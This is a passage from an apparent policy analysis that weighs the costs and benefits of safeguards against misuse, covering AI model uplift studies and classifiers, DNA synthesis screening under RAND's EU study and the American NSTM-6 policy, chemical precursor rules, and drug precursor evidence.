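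| Laboratory trial | 153 novices | Novices without a model | Models of mid-2025 | No significant gain in completing tasks |
| Digital tasks (2026) | Novices | Internet alone | Not named by Chan and colleagues | 4.16 times as accurate with a model |

The class exercise cannot show uplift, because nobody checked what the students could have found with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI added that comparison, and RAND assigned its teams at random. But both studies scored what people wrote and didn't require anyone to carry out a plan. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, a model of the same period, but didn't make clear whether the result was statistically significant.

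In the randomised laboratory trial, participants attempted physical tasks that stood in for parts of a virology procedure. Those with access to a model made modestly more progress on intermediate steps but were not significantly more likely to finish. This is the best evidence that a lack of hands-on skill still holds novices back, though a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect when few people succeed. For example, if a model doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, two groups of about 76 would be expected to produce about four and eight successes, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

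The gain was much larger in the study of digital tasks, which covered eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Help with the digital part can matter even while the physical part remains hard, because the chances of success at each can multiply. If a novice has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance is 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 4% without helping at the laboratory bench. Better planning alone cannot raise the overall chance above 5%, because the physical work remains as hard as before.

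Chan and colleagues also cite a critique of the laboratory results. It argues that researchers exaggerate the barrier of hands-on skill, and it shows that current frontier models, a newer generation than the trial used, can give accurate guidance through a demanding virology procedure. Only another laboratory trial could settle whether novices would succeed with that guidance. On a separate test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Such a score is better evidence of how much a model could help an expert than of whether an amateur could use that help.

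Peppin and colleagues concluded in mid-2025 that existing models did not pose an immediate risk. The largest developers sounded more worried that year. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within a few months, reach the company's threshold for harmful help to novices.

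The disagreement arises partly because the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, while the developers were describing newer ones. The two sides also placed the burden of proof differently. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence showed an increase in risk, whereas Anthropic asked whether it ruled one out, and with thin evidence the answer to both questions is no. Commercial interests may also influence either side. Several of the review's authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral AI, which could bear the cost of new restrictions, and the larger developers may like their models to seem powerful. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, which is consistent, since someone can doubt the evidence of danger and still favour a filter that adds less than 1% to the cost of training.

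The newer results make it hard to keep assuming that uplift is zero. They do not include a probability of attack, so any cost comparison has to assume one. Suppose that someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would cause $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If unguarded models double the chance of success, they add another $100 million a year, and a classifier that prevents four-fifths of that added harm is worth $80 million a year. Assume for simplicity that the imaginary developer is the only one. The 2026 classifier is then worth running at $20 million, but the 2025 version, at $313 million, is not.

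Both versions would be worthwhile if the harm were $1 trillion. If the harm were $100 billion and each refused answer were worth $50, even the 2026 classifier would cost too much, at $260 million. No experiment so far comes close to establishing these values, but the classifier's cost fell enough between 2025 and 2026 that much smaller estimates of uplift now justify running a classifier.

### The limit set by open-weight models

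A closed developer's safeguards do most good while nobody can download an equally capable model that lacks them. That period has become short. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates in 2025 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used general benchmark scores, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter. Moonshot's technical post on K3.1 Pro reports nearly equal scores on one coding test, 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

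A closed developer's safeguards still have value when an unguarded equivalent of its model appears three months later. In the example above, the classifier prevented $80 million of expected harm a year, so in three months it would prevent $20 million and cost $5 million to run. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which the classifier will protect. Over successive releases, closed developers' safeguards delay attackers' access to the newest capabilities by about three months each time.

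Precautions with a large initial cost are harder to justify, because a developer that postpones a release or retrains a model bears the full cost even if the benefit lasts only three months. A short lag therefore weakens the case for expensive delays by closed developers more than the case for cheap classifiers. Lifland (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's plans in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He is concerned mainly with keeping superintelligent AI under control, which he expects to require many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

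For weapons misuse, the obvious way to get more than three months is for open developers to take their own precautions. They can act only before release, so data filtering suits them best. Moonshot cut back its hacking data, which shows that a leading open developer will sometimes accept a loss of capability when no law requires it. But the model was still good at hacking, and one rival that took no precautions would undo much of the benefit.

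Specialised biology models are further behind on safeguards. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only 3% of biological design tools had safeguards in 2025. Many of these tools come from academic groups, which could not easily pay for a monitoring team like Anthropic's. Stewart also expects some developers of language models to publish them without safeguards.

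A model's size offers some protection against misuse for now. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. Most users of such a model must rent access from a company that has the hardware, and that company could vet its customers and run classifiers much as a closed developer does. This protection will weaken as smaller models become as capable as today's largest.

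## Estimating what screening costs a DNA synthesis firm

Some DNA synthesis firms have screened their orders for about two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that firms could use voluntarily. This experience makes the costs of screening easier to estimate than the benefits, which depend on how often attacks and accidents would otherwise happen.

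### From order to shipment

When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of genetic material linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. It clears most orders at once and passes matches and near-matches to staff. The firm also checks the customer. According to RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), staff confirm the customer's identity and employer, consult lists of restricted parties, and ask whether the order makes scientific sense and whether the laboratory has the right facilities and approvals. They may then ship the order, ask for more information, agree a change with the customer, or refuse.

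Careful firms record the decision and report any order that still worries them. Reporting seems to be the weakest step in Europe. The providers RAND interviewed had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of none in the EU, and they did not know what the authorities did with reports. If nobody acts on a report, it takes up the firm's staff time and prevents very little.

Firms also differ over which sequences need closer review. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main trade body, all screen, but each keeps its own database. IBBIS, a non-profit, has set up a group of experts to agree on common definitions.

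### Where the money goes

In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) list three free screening tools and several commercial ones, some of which screen both the sequence and the customer on a firm's behalf. They find that human review costs more than the software, because judging an ambiguous sequence usually takes a highly skilled person.

The cost of review depends mainly on how many orders need it. RAND expects firms to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders under a legal mandate, and it assumes that checking the customer costs €100 per flagged order. At those rates, a hypothetical firm that fills 100,000 orders a year would flag 500 to 4,000 of them and spend €50,000 to €400,000 on customer checks.

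| Orders flagged | Cost of review per year | Cost spread over all orders | Share of a €100 order | Share of a €50 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €50,000 | €0.50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2% | €200,000 | €2 | 2% | 4% |
| 4% | €400,000 | €4 | 4% | 8% |

The last two columns show why screening becomes a heavier burden as DNA gets cheaper. Automation has steadily reduced the price of synthesis, but not the cost of an expert's time. If the price of an order halves and the cost of review stays the same, screening takes up twice the share of revenue, and a manager looking for savings will notice it more.

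Better tools could offset this. RAND considers its €100 figure cautious, and some companies told it that they now pay about $20 to check a customer. Hovde and colleagues expect newer software to send fewer orders to human reviewers. Sharing the work would also help. *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, an earlier report from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommended an international screening system that would be cheaper than existing arrangements and open to new companies.

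Hovde and colleagues interviewed synthesis firms and scientists who buy DNA, and nearly all of them said the biggest cost of screening came from not knowing what counts as good enough. Firms could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a supplier would stop or which documents would get them released.

As one remedy, Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government share its list of institutions registered to handle dangerous pathogens, so that researchers at those institutions could skip later checks. This would remove many pointless reviews, but it would leave the employer as the only check on an insider.

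### The British and European studies

Two recent studies weigh these costs against the benefits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the first in December 2025. As Hovde and colleagues describe it, the centre followed the British government's standard method and found that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits by lowering the risk of pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. The centre judged a mandate good value under most reasonable assumptions. Officials invited it to present the work to the science department and its advisers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

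A benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.5 to 1 leaves a wide margin for error. If a country spends £100 million and expects £350 million in benefits, it would still break even if the benefits were £250 million, or about 71%, lower than expected. It would also break even if the benefits were as expected but the cost were three and a half times as high.

RAND Europe's March 2026 study compares three policies with current practice in the EU. Voluntary guidance would consist of a code of conduct published by the EU. Funding conditions would require researchers with EU grants to buy from firms that screen. A mandate would cover all providers and professional users. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

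RAND calculated the yearly benefit of each policy roughly as

p × q × s × h

where p is the probability of a biological disaster in a year, q is the chance that it starts with a DNA order placed in the EU, s is the chance that the policy stops it, and h is the harm. It made separate estimates for accidents and attacks, and for four types of event, ranging from a global pandemic to a local release. It valued lost life and health in money, as EU guidelines recommend.

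The full model has more than 200 inputs. RAND gave each uncertain input a range, then calculated the costs and benefits 1,000 times, each time using one value drawn from every range, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The table gives the average yearly result over ten years in millions of euros, and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

| Policy | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Attacks stopped |
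|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 38 (18 to 72) | 180 (0 to 770) | 140 (−40 to 720) | 1% |
| Funding conditions | 140 (50 to 300) | 920 (50 to 3,390) | 780 (−70 to 3,250) | 6% |
| Mandate | 660 (150 to 1,710) | 4,100 (300 to 14,800) | 3,500 (−400 to 14,000) | 35% |

RAND's headline estimate of a mandate's net benefit, €4.6 billion a year, is for 2036, when the market will be larger. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion a year. By either estimate, the EU would gain about €6 for each €1 it spends.

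Moving from funding conditions to a mandate would cost another €520 million a year and add about €3.2 billion in benefits, so the added benefit is also about six times the added cost. It helps to assess this step separately because an average ratio can hide a last step that isn't worth taking. Funding conditions have a slightly better ratio than a mandate, but they miss most of the available benefit.

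The mandate is worthwhile in this model even though it removes very little of the total risk, because the potential harm is so large. RAND assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of a pandemic of human origin that would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. If the harm is €20 trillion, the expected harm for that year is €200 billion. The mandate's benefit in 2027 is €2.9 billion, or about 1.5% of the expected harm. Most such disasters would not begin with a European DNA order, and screening would not stop all of those that did.

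### Who would bear the cost

Synthesis firms would pay about 40% of the cost of a European screening mandate, or €270 million a year. The largest cost, at €310 million, comes from research that scientists would delay, abandon or move abroad. Researchers' paperwork accounts for €69 million and public administration for less than €20 million.

Wrongly refused orders account for little of the lost research. RAND expects firms to turn away between 0.01% and 0.11% of orders by mistake, at least ten times the present rate, because possible legal penalties will make them more cautious. But it expects researchers to place 0.6% fewer orders, through fear of legal trouble, higher prices or a move outside the EU. It estimates the loss to the EU at €1,000 per missing order, with a range of €100 to €3,100.

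Altogether, RAND estimates that a mandate would raise the price of ordering DNA by about 20% if firms passed the full cost on to their customers. A cost of that size is serious for a company that sells DNA, but most of its customers would barely notice it. Synthetic DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so the total cost of research would rise by at most 0.2%.

RAND assumes that if screening became compulsory, legal review, management and other indirect costs would add between one and three times the direct cost of screening, making up half to three-quarters of a firm's total. This assumption comes from a Canadian study of regulation in general. Hovde and colleagues instead expect clear rules to make compliance cheaper, because firms would know how much screening is enough. Both effects could occur, and only experience with a mandate can show which is larger.

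### How much rests on guesses

The most important guess is the probability of a disaster. RAND started from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the yearly chance of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5%, given AI's capability at the time. RAND used 1%. Deliberate or accidental pandemics on that scale are too rare for anyone to check such a number against past events. The estimate already includes some help from AI, so safeguards on AI models would leave less harm for screening to prevent.

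RAND worked out how far some of its guesses could be wrong before a mandate stopped being worthwhile in 2036.

| Input | RAND's estimate | The mandate fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a major pandemic of human origin | About 1% | Below 0.06% |
| Harm to the EU from such an event | €12 trillion to €28 trillion | Below €1 trillion |
| Research that stops or leaves the EU | 0.6% | Above 11% |
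| Compliance with the mandate | Not a single figure | Below 20% |

These thresholds are reassuring, but each assumes that the rest of the model is right, and errors can combine. If the benefits were half as large as RAND estimates and the costs twice as high, the European ratio would fall from about 6 to about 1.5. The same two errors would reduce the British ratio to less than 0.9, so a mandate would cost more than it saved. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7% of RAND's own simulations, mostly when the randomly drawn probability of disaster was low.

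RAND had little direct evidence about how companies and scientists would react. It interviewed three providers, one screening expert and one user of synthetic DNA, and held discussions with EU officials. It also had to assume how many attackers would know about screening and how hard they would try to avoid it. Its estimates of how many attacks each policy would stop depend on those assumptions, so the 35% figure for a mandate is a modelling result rather than a measured success rate.

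The second study is also weaker confirmation of the first than it seems, because RAND adapted its model from the British one. If the British model's structure is flawed, the European result may be flawed too.

RAND carried out the work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder whose staff say they want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen orders and customers by 2030, while legitimate buyers still get genetic material cheaply and easily (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). RAND states that its funders have no influence over its findings, and describes its method in enough detail for a critic to change the inputs. Hovde and colleagues are also advocates. Two of them work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours a mandate, and they summarise the British study in a paper that argues for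 one.

The ratios of 3.5 and 6 still suggest that screening is probably worthwhile, because it costs far less than a pandemic would, and the estimates could be wrong by a wide margin without changing that. But the ratios are too uncertain to show that screening is a better use of money than another precaution with a ratio of, say, 4.

### What screening misses

Hovde and colleagues cite expert estimates that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, but the evidence for that figure is thin. It may come from the main trade body's claim, made since 2009, that its members, who promise to screen, hold about 80% of the gene synthesis market. RAND notes that nobody has verified this claim.

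Screening looks much less common when measured by the number of companies. A map compiled by IBBIS lists 1,000 synthesis companies in 81 countries and identifies only 69 as known to screen, while the practices of most of the others are unknown. The two counts can both be roughly right, because five large companies, all members of the trade body, earn nearly half of the world's gene synthesis revenue. IFP, a think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and an industry could screen 80% of its orders while remaining far below that share of providers.

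AI may also make the sequence check less reliable, because software that looks for known dangers can miss a new design that works in a similar way. Stewart reports that leading scientists take this threat seriously, although the evidence on its size is mixed. Some screening tools missed AI-designed sequences until their developers updated them. A firm therefore has to pay for ongoing maintenance and testing as well as the original software. RAND assumes that regulators and companies will keep up, and its estimated benefits would be too high if they fell behind.

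Benchtop synthesis machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine and build screening into it, but somebody then has to keep the screening up to date for as long as the machine works.

Foreign sellers limit what any one government can do. In RAND's model, purchases from outside the EU account for most of the attacks that a European mandate fails to stop. A large market still has some influence abroad, because international firms often prefer to use one procedure for all their customers. RAND estimates that this influence could raise the benefits of a European mandate by about half, but treats this as a scenario and excludes it from the main estimate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect if foreign companies must meet American standards to sell to American customers.

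### The American policy of November 2026

For now, the United States has chosen to promote screening through conditions on federal funding. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". The government will phase in the requirements, which will apply in full from October 2027.

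To be certified, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The supplier must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, so a university can see where its staff may buy.

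Much of this existed before as advice. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the federal health preparedness office ASPR, recommended that suppliers verify the recipients of dangerous sequences and keep records of transfers. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal funding but relied largely on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under NSTM-6, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences that need attention, and test both screeners and suppliers. This moves some costs from companies to the government, since each firm no longer has to decide what counts as good screening. It should also reduce the uncertainty that Hovde and colleagues found expensive.

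The penalties fall mainly on those who take federal money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants has a strong reason to control where its laboratories buy DNA, even if the orders are worth very little.

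Screening still requires people to do the checking. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by the journal *Science*, quotes several American experts on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approves, and expects the policy to create an enormous amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

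NTI reports that under NSTM-6 a new benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the many machines already in laboratories remain a risk, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. Replacing old machines would be expensive, and the policy leaves open who should pay. Gronvall considers screening one of many necessary tools and would also like more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

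The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still order from uncertified suppliers. A firm that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires it to. In RAND's European model, funding conditions stopped 6% of attacks and a mandate stopped 35%. The American figures will differ because federal grants and EU grants cover different shares of their markets, but NSTM-6 has the same basic weakness. A future president can also change it without congressional approval.

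### Why careful firms want a law

Many synthesis firms want the government to require screening, even though a law would add to their costs, because firms that don't screen can undercut those that do. Suppose two firms can each make an order for $90 and sell it for $100, and screening adds $5 to the cost. The firm that screens earns $5 on each order, while its rival earns $10. The rival can cut its price to $94 and still earn $4, but the firm that screens would lose $1 at that price. If a law makes both firms screen, neither can profitably sell for less than $95, and the first firm no longer loses customers because it screens.

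Customers put competitive pressure on firms that screen. A laboratory would hardly notice if all DNA became 5% more expensive, but it has a reason to choose the cheaper of two identical products. Because the security benefit goes to outsiders, a precaution can bring society several times what it costs and still lose money for the company that takes it.

The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole national market. Protecting their reputation is another motive. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives think even a near miss could damage the reputation of the entire industry. A careful firm can't protect itself from that by screening only its own orders.

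Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in early 2026. It would require synthesis firms to screen both orders and customers. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

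NTI wants the combined bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal money. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules, which it would review every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. Such a law would make screening mandatory in the United States, where it is now a condition of federal funding. By RAND's reasoning, that should raise both the costs and the benefits several times over.

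### The worry about regulatory capture

Established companies that ask for regulation may want protection from new competitors. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to serve its own interests, for example by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford. Hopkins counts regulatory capture among the main challenges for screening policy.

Hovde and colleagues think the danger is small. About four companies control much of the market for bulk DNA, but they compete fiercely, and dozens of smaller firms sell specialised products such as very long sequences. Newcomers to the bulk market struggle more with the large firms' cheaper manufacturing than with the cost of screening. Specialised DNA is so difficult to make that screening is only a small part of the cost. Small firms also tend to work closely with their customers, so they may already know most of what they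 would learn from a customer check.

This argument is persuasive for expensive products but less so for cheap ones. If certification cost every firm $100,000 a year, a company with a million orders would pay 10 cents per order, while one with 5,000 orders would pay $20. That $20 is 2% of a $1,000 order but 20% of a $100 one. Hovde and colleagues argue that screening may be more cost-effective in the United States because large companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders, which also implies that small companies are at a disadvantage. RAND also expects smaller firms to carry a heavier relative burden unless governments design the rules carefully.

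Exempting small firms would protect competition but weaken security, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. A better policy would keep the duty to screen for everyone and reduce what it costs small firms to comply. Hovde and colleagues suggest simpler paperwork for start-ups, and a government could also pay part of their certification costs. Either measure would cost little compared with the benefits estimated in the two studies, if those estimates are even roughly right.

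NSTM-6 has NIST write the standard, so the large synthesis companies cannot simply turn their own procedures into law. But if NIST lacks money and staff, it may have to depend on those companies for expertise. Firms that sell screening services also have an interest in strict rules. Hovde and colleagues expect a mandate to help that business grow, and Hopkins recommends expanding it. Free software limits how much those firms can charge only if NIST verifies at least one free tool. Otherwise, a new synthesis firm would have to buy its screening from a commercial supplier or pay to have its own system approved.

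## Estimating what controls cost chemical distributors

Chemical distributors can learn less from an order than DNA synthesis firms can, because an order for a chemical with many lawful uses gives little indication of how the buyer will use it. Their staff have to assess the customer instead.

Resale makes this harder. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) describes the trade in explosives precursors, chemicals people can misuse to make bombs at home. Homemade explosives are a different threat from chemical weapons, but the rules against them apply to the same kind of company. Manufacturers use most of their output within their own corporate groups or sell it to firms that make it into other products. They sell a small share in bulk to distributors, who repack it for smaller businesses and easily lose track of what those customers do with it.

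There are also many sellers. A rough count for the Commission in January 2018 found more than 100 retailers of a single listed chemical on one online marketplace in one country. In the United States, about 45,000 facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. By comparison, the IBBIS map of DNA synthesis companies lists 1,000 worldwide.

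### Who pays for each duty

Regulators have tried five main duties, and each one spreads its costs differently.

| Duty | Who does the work | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for private buyers | Authorities check each applicant's background | Buyers pay and wait; sellers lose some sales |
| Limits on strength or quantity | Manufacturers change products and labels | Buyers make do with weaker products |
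| Customer checks | Sales staff ask about the buyer's trade and intended use | Lawful buyers lose time, and sellers turn some away by mistake |
| Reports of suspicious purchases | Sellers report; the authorities follow up | Innocent customers come under suspicion |
| Site security | Owners pay for fences, access controls and staff checks | Taxpayers pay the inspectors |

The Commission estimated that reporting suspicious purchases takes roughly one day a month, or €3,600 a year at an assumed €300 a day. That is negligible for a national distributor but could exceed a small shop's profit on the product. Some retailers have stopped selling certain restricted chemicals even where licensed customers may still buy them. This inconveniences lawful buyers, but it also leaves the authorities with fewer sellers to train and inspect.

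Licensing changes lawful demand. Applications fell significantly every year after the EU's first rules took effect, and the Commission thinks the cost and effort of applying deterred people. Manufacturers responded with weaker products and substitutes. The fall in applications is poor evidence about attackers, because few of them would apply for a licence that requires a background check.

### The American programme that lapsed

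From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) governed security at the most dangerous American sites. Owners had to tell the government if they held a large enough amount of any listed chemical. The list had more than 300 chemicals, including precursors of explosives and chemical weapons. By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, rated about 3,200 facilities as high-risk, or 7% of the total. Each needed a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

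An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee gives a rough idea of the public cost. It would have set aside $70 million to run CFATS, or about $22,000 for each high-risk site. Supervising all 45,000 facilities at that rate would cost nearly $1 billion. Owners' spending on guards, fences and paperwork would be extra.

Vetting staff for links to terrorism cost the government very little. GAO reports that CISA spent about $500,000 a year on it for roughly eight years. When the programme ended, CISA was vetting about 500,000 people, so the cost was around $1 per person per year. The checks identified 13 people on the government's terrorist watchlist, at a cost to the agency of about $300,000 each. Being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But if even one match in 3,000 would otherwise have led to an attack causing $1 billion in harm, the vetting was worth what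 the agency spent. Including what employers spent on submitting names would raise that threshold somewhat.

Only the government has access to the watchlist, so a chemical company cannot do this vetting itself. The government is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this one precaution, even though the company owns the site and employs the staff.

Congress let CFATS's authority expire in July 2023, and GAO still described the programme as discontinued in September 2026. CISA can no longer require facilities to assess their own security or order them to fix weaknesses. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has cut most of the site visits it offered under a voluntary scheme. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer companies voluntary vetting of their staff. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, refused, citing legal, privacy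 and resource concerns.

The companies that CFATS regulated want it back. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* asks for its return and singles out employee vetting. According to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, the distributors' trade association complained that the lapse left facilities to face threats "on their own". These appeals suggest that the regulated firms found the duties bearable. But many of them had presumably already paid for their fences and cameras, so a revival would cost them less than it would cost a newly regulated company.

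Nobody has measured how the lapse of CFATS affected security. CISA officials told GAO that they had not assessed it, and GAO found the programme's old inspection data too unreliable to analyse. As a result, the lapse provides little evidence of how much the controls achieved.

### The European rules on explosives precursors

The EU's current regulation, 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars private buyers from obtaining certain chemicals above a set strength. Member states may license some purchases, but EUbusiness reports that they must first carry out security screening, including a criminal background check.

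Professional buyers need no licence, but according to a European Parliament summary, sellers must assess whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade. If they have reasonable grounds for doubt, they may refuse the sale and must report it. This gives distributors the authority that Rosenzweig thought should accompany liability. The text that the European Union adopted in 2019 treats anyone who supplies a precursor to someone else as an "economic operator", so each reseller has the same duties as the one before.

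The Commission forecast in 2018 how much its proposed changes would add each year to the cost of the existing rules. The table gives the figures in millions of euros.

| Change | Businesses | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting more chemicals | 17.7 to 57.3 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Ending a simpler system of registering sales | 2.4 to 6.4 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Tightening and harmonising licences | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 |
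| Training sales staff | 3.2 to 17.9 | None |
| Inspections and training for officials | No estimate | 5.3 to 10.3 |
| Total | 23.8 to 82.6 | 8.1 to 18.2 |

Businesses would also pay €5.5 million to €25.3 million in one-time start-up costs. Restricting more chemicals accounts for about 70% of their yearly costs, so the length of the list affects costs more than the amount of training does. The Commission also expected simpler, more uniform rules to save companies €25 million to €75 million, which would offset most of the new costs.

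The totals leave out lost profits. For one widely used acid, the Commission estimated these at €10 million to €30 million, assuming that half the affected customers would switch to alternatives. Part of that loss would be a transfer to makers of the alternatives. Hobbyists who have to give up an activity also lose out, but the Commission put no price on their loss.

The Commission expected €500 million in benefits from less crime and terrorism, which looks too high. By its own figures, terrorist attacks with explosives cost the EU €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016, both unusually bad years. If the benefit is meant to be yearly, the new rules would have to prevent damage equal to 85% of the 2016 total, beyond what the old rules already prevented. The rules could still be worthwhile with a much smaller effect. At the top of the cost range, businesses and authorities would together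 pay about €101 million a year, and preventing 17% of damage on the scale of 2016 would cover that.

The Commission rejected a stricter option as disproportionate. It would have banned all private purchases of restricted chemicals and sent a record of every professional purchase to the authorities in real time. The Commission expected this option to raise companies' costs and administrative burden by 10% to 30% overall. That judgement concerned attacks costing hundreds of millions of euros a year. Real-time records could be worth their cost for a chemical that someone might use to kill thousands, provided the police had a good chance of identifying the dangerous purchase.

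All these numbers are forecasts. Article 21 of the regulation provided for a check on them by requiring the European Commission to evaluate the rules by 2 February 2026. The Commission's now-closed consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, asked about costs and benefits and ways to control alternative precursors.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention works mainly through manufacturers and governments. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use, while companies make some Schedule 3 chemicals in very large volumes. Companies that handle more than set amounts declare their activities to their governments, which pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors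 can then visit the sites.

The convention also restricts trade between countries. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, for a few permitted purposes such as medical research, and both governments must notify the OPCW in advance. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, apart from some dilute mixtures and consumer goods. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, members need a certificate from its government stating how the buyer will use them. Because 193 states have joined, the rules about non-members now affect very little trade.

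The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration and inspection duties cost distributors little. Site declarations cover making, processing and consuming the chemicals, so a company that only buys and resells within one country usually has nothing to declare under the treaty, though national law may require more. Manufacturers have to complete paperwork and provide staff during inspections. Member states fund the OPCW, whose total budget is roughly €80 million a year.

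The convention was designed mainly to deal with state arsenals, and it has achieved a great deal against them. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But a small domestic sale to a private buyer can fall outside the declarations, and stopping it depends on national law and the seller.

### Evidence from drug precursors

The best measurements of what supplier controls achieve come from research on illegal drugs, although even there evidence is scarce. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, complains that policymakers seldom ask for evidence. He was responding to Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009), which examined what happened after the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies in mid-1995. The two had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

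The two economists tracked the drug's price and purity, and measures of harm and crime, before and after the closures. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%. So many separate measures moved sharply at the same time that coincidence is unlikely.

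Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and drug arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even at the height of the shortage. In their conclusion, quoted in *It’s hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia credit the initial success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin.

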